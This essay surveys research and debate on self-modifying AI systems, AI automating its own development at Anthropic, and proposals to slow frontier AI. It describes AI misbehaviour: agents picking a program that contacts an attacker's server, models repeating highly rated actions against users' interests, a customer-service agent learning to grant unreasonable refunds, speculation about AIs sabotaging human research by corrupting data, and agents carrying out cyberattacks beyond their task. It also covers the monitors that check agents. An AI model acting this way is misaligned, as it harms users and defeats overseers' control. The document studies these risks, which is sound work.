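The new workflow had the agent make three attempts and then choose among them. This looked harmless, but the agent favoured more detailed answers, and in one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

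Memory can also give an agent a bad derived goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which some action had earned good ratings, and gave them to seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the action even though it was now against the interests of the user or the business. One model told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Without the histories, no model made such mistakes, so deleting the memory would restore the earlier behaviour. Since the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment does not show how often agents would form misleading memories themselves.

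Tools raise a different problem, because an agent may keep its goal without knowing what it has added to itself. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and offered the projects to agents. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them, though a warning to check for danger raised this to 69.0%. Agents also misused tools they had made. One agent made a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, so somebody could still identify the patients.

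Wang and colleagues argue that tests of present behaviour cannot show that a self-modifying system will stay safe, because they examine the current version and not how it will learn. For example, a program that learns from both task rewards and human corrections could gradually give the corrections less weight while still passing every test. Shao and colleagues observed a simpler case in a simulated customer-service agent that formed its own memories over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50, so a check at that point would have given no warning. The agent then received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

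## Whether such systems should be built

The argument against building a self-modifying AI system has three premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee what goal the system will have after it has changed itself many times.
2. The system could become too capable for people to correct.
3. The harm it did could be irreversible.

Wang accepts the first premise but does not think it is a reason to stop. Finnveden and his co-authors partly dispute it. They think an institution run by AI could probably eliminate any drift it wanted to, though this helps only if its original goal was right. Some commenters on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang dispute the other two premises. One compares an AI system that gets loose to an escaped criminal, who does tolerable damage but doesn't build an empire, because society is stronger than he is. Another replies that in every successful revolution, part of a society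 has overthrown a government that was trying to stop it.

Even if all three premises are true, not building the system means losing its benefits. Suppose it would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year for the next 1,000 years, and a disaster at the start would wipe out all of them. Waiting ten years would lose about 10 units. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to 3%, which saves 2% of 1,000, or about 20 units, but not if it lowers the chance only to 4.5%, which saves about 5. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much people would learn about safety in the meantime.

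### Safety research first, or all research together

Muehlhauser wanted people to speed up AI safety research and slow down capabilities research, so that the first superhuman system would be safe. He said almost all the resources were going into capabilities. Yet researchers could already work on some safety problems, such as finding out what people want, without knowing how to build an advanced system.

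Wang thought this was the wrong order because he expected safety to come mainly from education. He compared designers to parents, who can't be required to have only babies who will never become criminals. To educate AI systems well, people must understand how they work, and Wang expected researchers to learn this mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs". He also thought that banning research because of imaginary risks would harm humanity at least as much as risky research would. In his view, nobody had the evidence or arguments to justify asking others to slow down, though anyone was free to promote a different line of research.

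Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would say the same about other fields, and gave the example of the virologist Ron Fouchier, who had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus. Muehlhauser argued that if more research on every related topic always increased safety, people should vigorously look for ways to make the virus deadlier. Wang did not answer this directly. Muehlhauser admitted that designing a reliably friendly system looked impossible at the time, but thought that hard problems often look impossible until somebody has a few key insights.

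One reader accepted Wang's comparison between building an advanced AI system and raising a child but, unlike Wang, concluded that trying to build one sounds deeply irresponsible, because the result is far more uncertain. Wang's argument might show that money spent on safety research is wasted, but it gives no reason to keep funding research on capabilities. Other readers asked who could cut that funding in a way that would stop progress worldwide. That is a fair question about feasibility, but designers still have a reason not to build a system if they cannot build safety in and a failure could be permanent.

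Wang is more persuasive about the need for experiments. One commenter took his main point to be that even a safe design may need trials on small models before launch. But testing a system that can improve itself may amount to releasing it. Another participant suggested calculating how long a program would need to outgrow its testers. If it needed at least 35 minutes, they could safely run it for 30. A critic replied that learning happens in jumps and that some programs may learn much faster than average, so he would run it for a minute at most and then study the results. Nobody can make such a calculation without first defining self-improvement and deciding how to measure it.

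Researchers now have working self-modifying systems to study, and some of these became less safe as they trained on their own data. Wang said in 2012 that this kind of evidence was missing. This evidence does not show that a catastrophe is likely, but it gives people better grounds for asking developers to slow down.

### Why reflection may not repair a bad goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they reject the hope that a very intelligent system would correct a bad goal by itself once it understood what its makers had wanted.

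Part of their answer is the familiar argument for goal preservation. A system whose goal is to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will keep that goal, because keeping it leads to more giant cheesecakes. People likewise keep their own goals. They know natural selection shaped them to spread their genes, yet most would rather love a few children than spend their lives at sperm and egg donor clinics.

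Yudkowsky and Soares add that reflection makes the eventual goal harder to predict. A trained system is likely to start with conflicting impulses, and it will use some of them to decide which others to keep. For example, curiosity is a rough guide to which information is worth having. A system that values curiosity for its own sake will keep it, while one that doesn't may replace it with explicit calculation. Kindness could disappear in the same way. Small differences at the start could therefore lead to very different goals, just as some adults trace their outlook to a thought they happened to have at about six.

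This gives more support to the claim that the result would be unpredictable than to the claim that kindness would be lost. A system that already valued kindness for its own sake would protect it, for the same reason that the baker protects its goal of making cheesecakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems are unlikely to value kindness in this way, but they offer no measurements. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because developers can test and retrain a model before it starts to change itself, while natural selection has no developer to examine what it produces.

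### Whether a system would want to improve itself

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to improve themselves if they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most systems capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved system would threaten the original in the same way that superhuman AI threatens people.

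Suppose an AI system trained to make paperclips builds a more capable successor and trains it with the same scoring rule. Salib notes that a trained system often learns a goal that only resembles the one its scoring rule rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys when keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. The paperclip maker may similarly have learned to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that. The successor is better by the scoring rule but a disaster by the original's goal, because it uses up the metal that could have been bent.

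Salib argues that a system's behaviour depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving its own goals to an improved version. He expects it to recognise the risk first, because most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, but few can advance AI research and nobody has worked out how to align a superhuman system. He therefore predicts that progress will pause once AI systems reach roughly human ability, if the systems have any influence over it.

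A system could avoid the problem by making exact copies of itself, since they would have the same learned goal. Salib replies that if the goal is to maximise the metal that this particular system bends, each copy becomes a competitor. He expects such goals to be common because scoring rules usually reward a system only for what it does itself. But this fits poorly with his own argument. If training can teach a system to value bending metal instead of making paperclips, it can also teach the system to value bent metal, whoever bends it, and then its copies would help it. Salib also warns that large groups can act against their members' goals, as corporations sometimes do.

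If two systems share a goal, most of the conflict between them disappears. Salib acknowledges that if both systems get credit for every paperclip in the universe, their goals always agree, and that a system might gladly let a perfectly aligned successor replace it. The original's survival is therefore less important than his comparison with people suggests, and the main question is whether the successor will serve the original's goal. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, he applies the same reasoning to a system that edits itself instead of building a separate successor. If the edit changes its goal, the new version will not want to change back.

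Even a serious risk of losing the goal may not deter the system. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal by staying as it is, 1,000 if it builds a successor that shares the goal, and none if the successor does not. It should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If a successor that shares the goal would achieve only 200 units, the chance must be above 50%. Salib's conclusion therefore requires both that alignment be hard and that the gain from a successor be fairly small.

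Some systems would not weigh the risk at all. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent would favor a successor with an easier goal, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself because the program around it made it do so. Salib excludes tools that people use to improve AI if those tools have no model of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. His argument therefore has little bearing on AI development that people direct.

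People also build AI despite understanding the risk, which Salib attributes partly to arms races. He thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because there may be few of them and they could show each other their code. They might sabotage human research to keep people from building more capable rivals, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. If so, a system that refused to improve itself could still be very hard for people to control.

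### Building something else

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals. One part would form theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

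Such a system has no goal in the world to protect, so it lacks the main reason to resist correction. But if people repeatedly asked it, for example, which action would most increase a company's profits and had a program carry out each answer, the combination would behave like an agent. They could also ask how to build a better AI system, a use of tools that Salib singles out for close scrutiny. The proposal therefore needs both a safe design and rules about what people may connect to the system. Developers may find these rules hard to accept because agents that act by themselves save more labour.

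Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in the same year that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. They describe a scale of autonomy and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Their position allows useful agents with limited powers, and applying it does not require knowing an agent's goal. It is hard to decide how much autonomy to allow. An agent may need permission for every action and still influence its own successor if the people giving permission are too busy to check its work. A ban on full autonomy alone would also permit nearly all the ways AI systems now help develop AI.

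METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

### How much of AI development AI now does

Anthropic publishes figures on how much AI contributes to its own AI research and development. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of this research and development in August 2026, up from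 less than 1% in February. It had reached at least level 3 in more than 90% of the work and level 5 in none of it.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The figures therefore depend on Claude's assessment of its own contribution, and the steep rise would be more convincing if outsiders repeated the measurement.

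Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a standard test in which Claude speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company warns that this does not measure how much faster real training becomes. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

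Claude is less impressive at choosing what to do. The company asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion in 64% of these cases. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

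In a longer project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents did not decide what counted as an improvement.

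If AI systems take over those decisions too, mistakes could carry over from one version to the next. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. It also says models might solve the problem themselves, or be wise enough to stop development if they could not, which is close to what Salib predicts.

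Keeping people involved is difficult when about 30,000 agents are working at once, as they were on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before it is carried out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week for further automatic review, and people examine about 50 of the most serious. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) notes that the company considers this figure conservative, because it excludes work that helps safety and capabilities equally.

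### Slowing down

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to take part if it could verify that other leading developers were doing the same. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be hard because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. Anthropic thought that stopping alone would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who was in the lead.

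In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI capabilities. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (Indian Express, 2026) gives his two reasons, that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

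Amodei shares Wang's 2012 view that researchers learn about safety from working systems, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". But he concludes, as Muehlhauser did in 2012, that developers should give safety research time to catch up.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Shirin Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). Ghaffary also reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies could control the pace themselves, while Mark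 Zuckerberg of Meta favoured relying on independent evaluators and advisers.

In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

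Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is far too little. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver should stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. The voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would then add 84 days, well short of the extra time Amodei said would help. The proposed law might meet Amodei's standard, since its waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is near the lower end of that time.

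Even the longer wait would help only if testers could find a problem in that time. A model might pass its tests and develop a fault later, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did. This could happen while the model is working on its successor.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei about how much time researchers need. Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States is not that far ahead of China, he thinks the two countries probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer of an agreement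 was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race ahead, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay in front.
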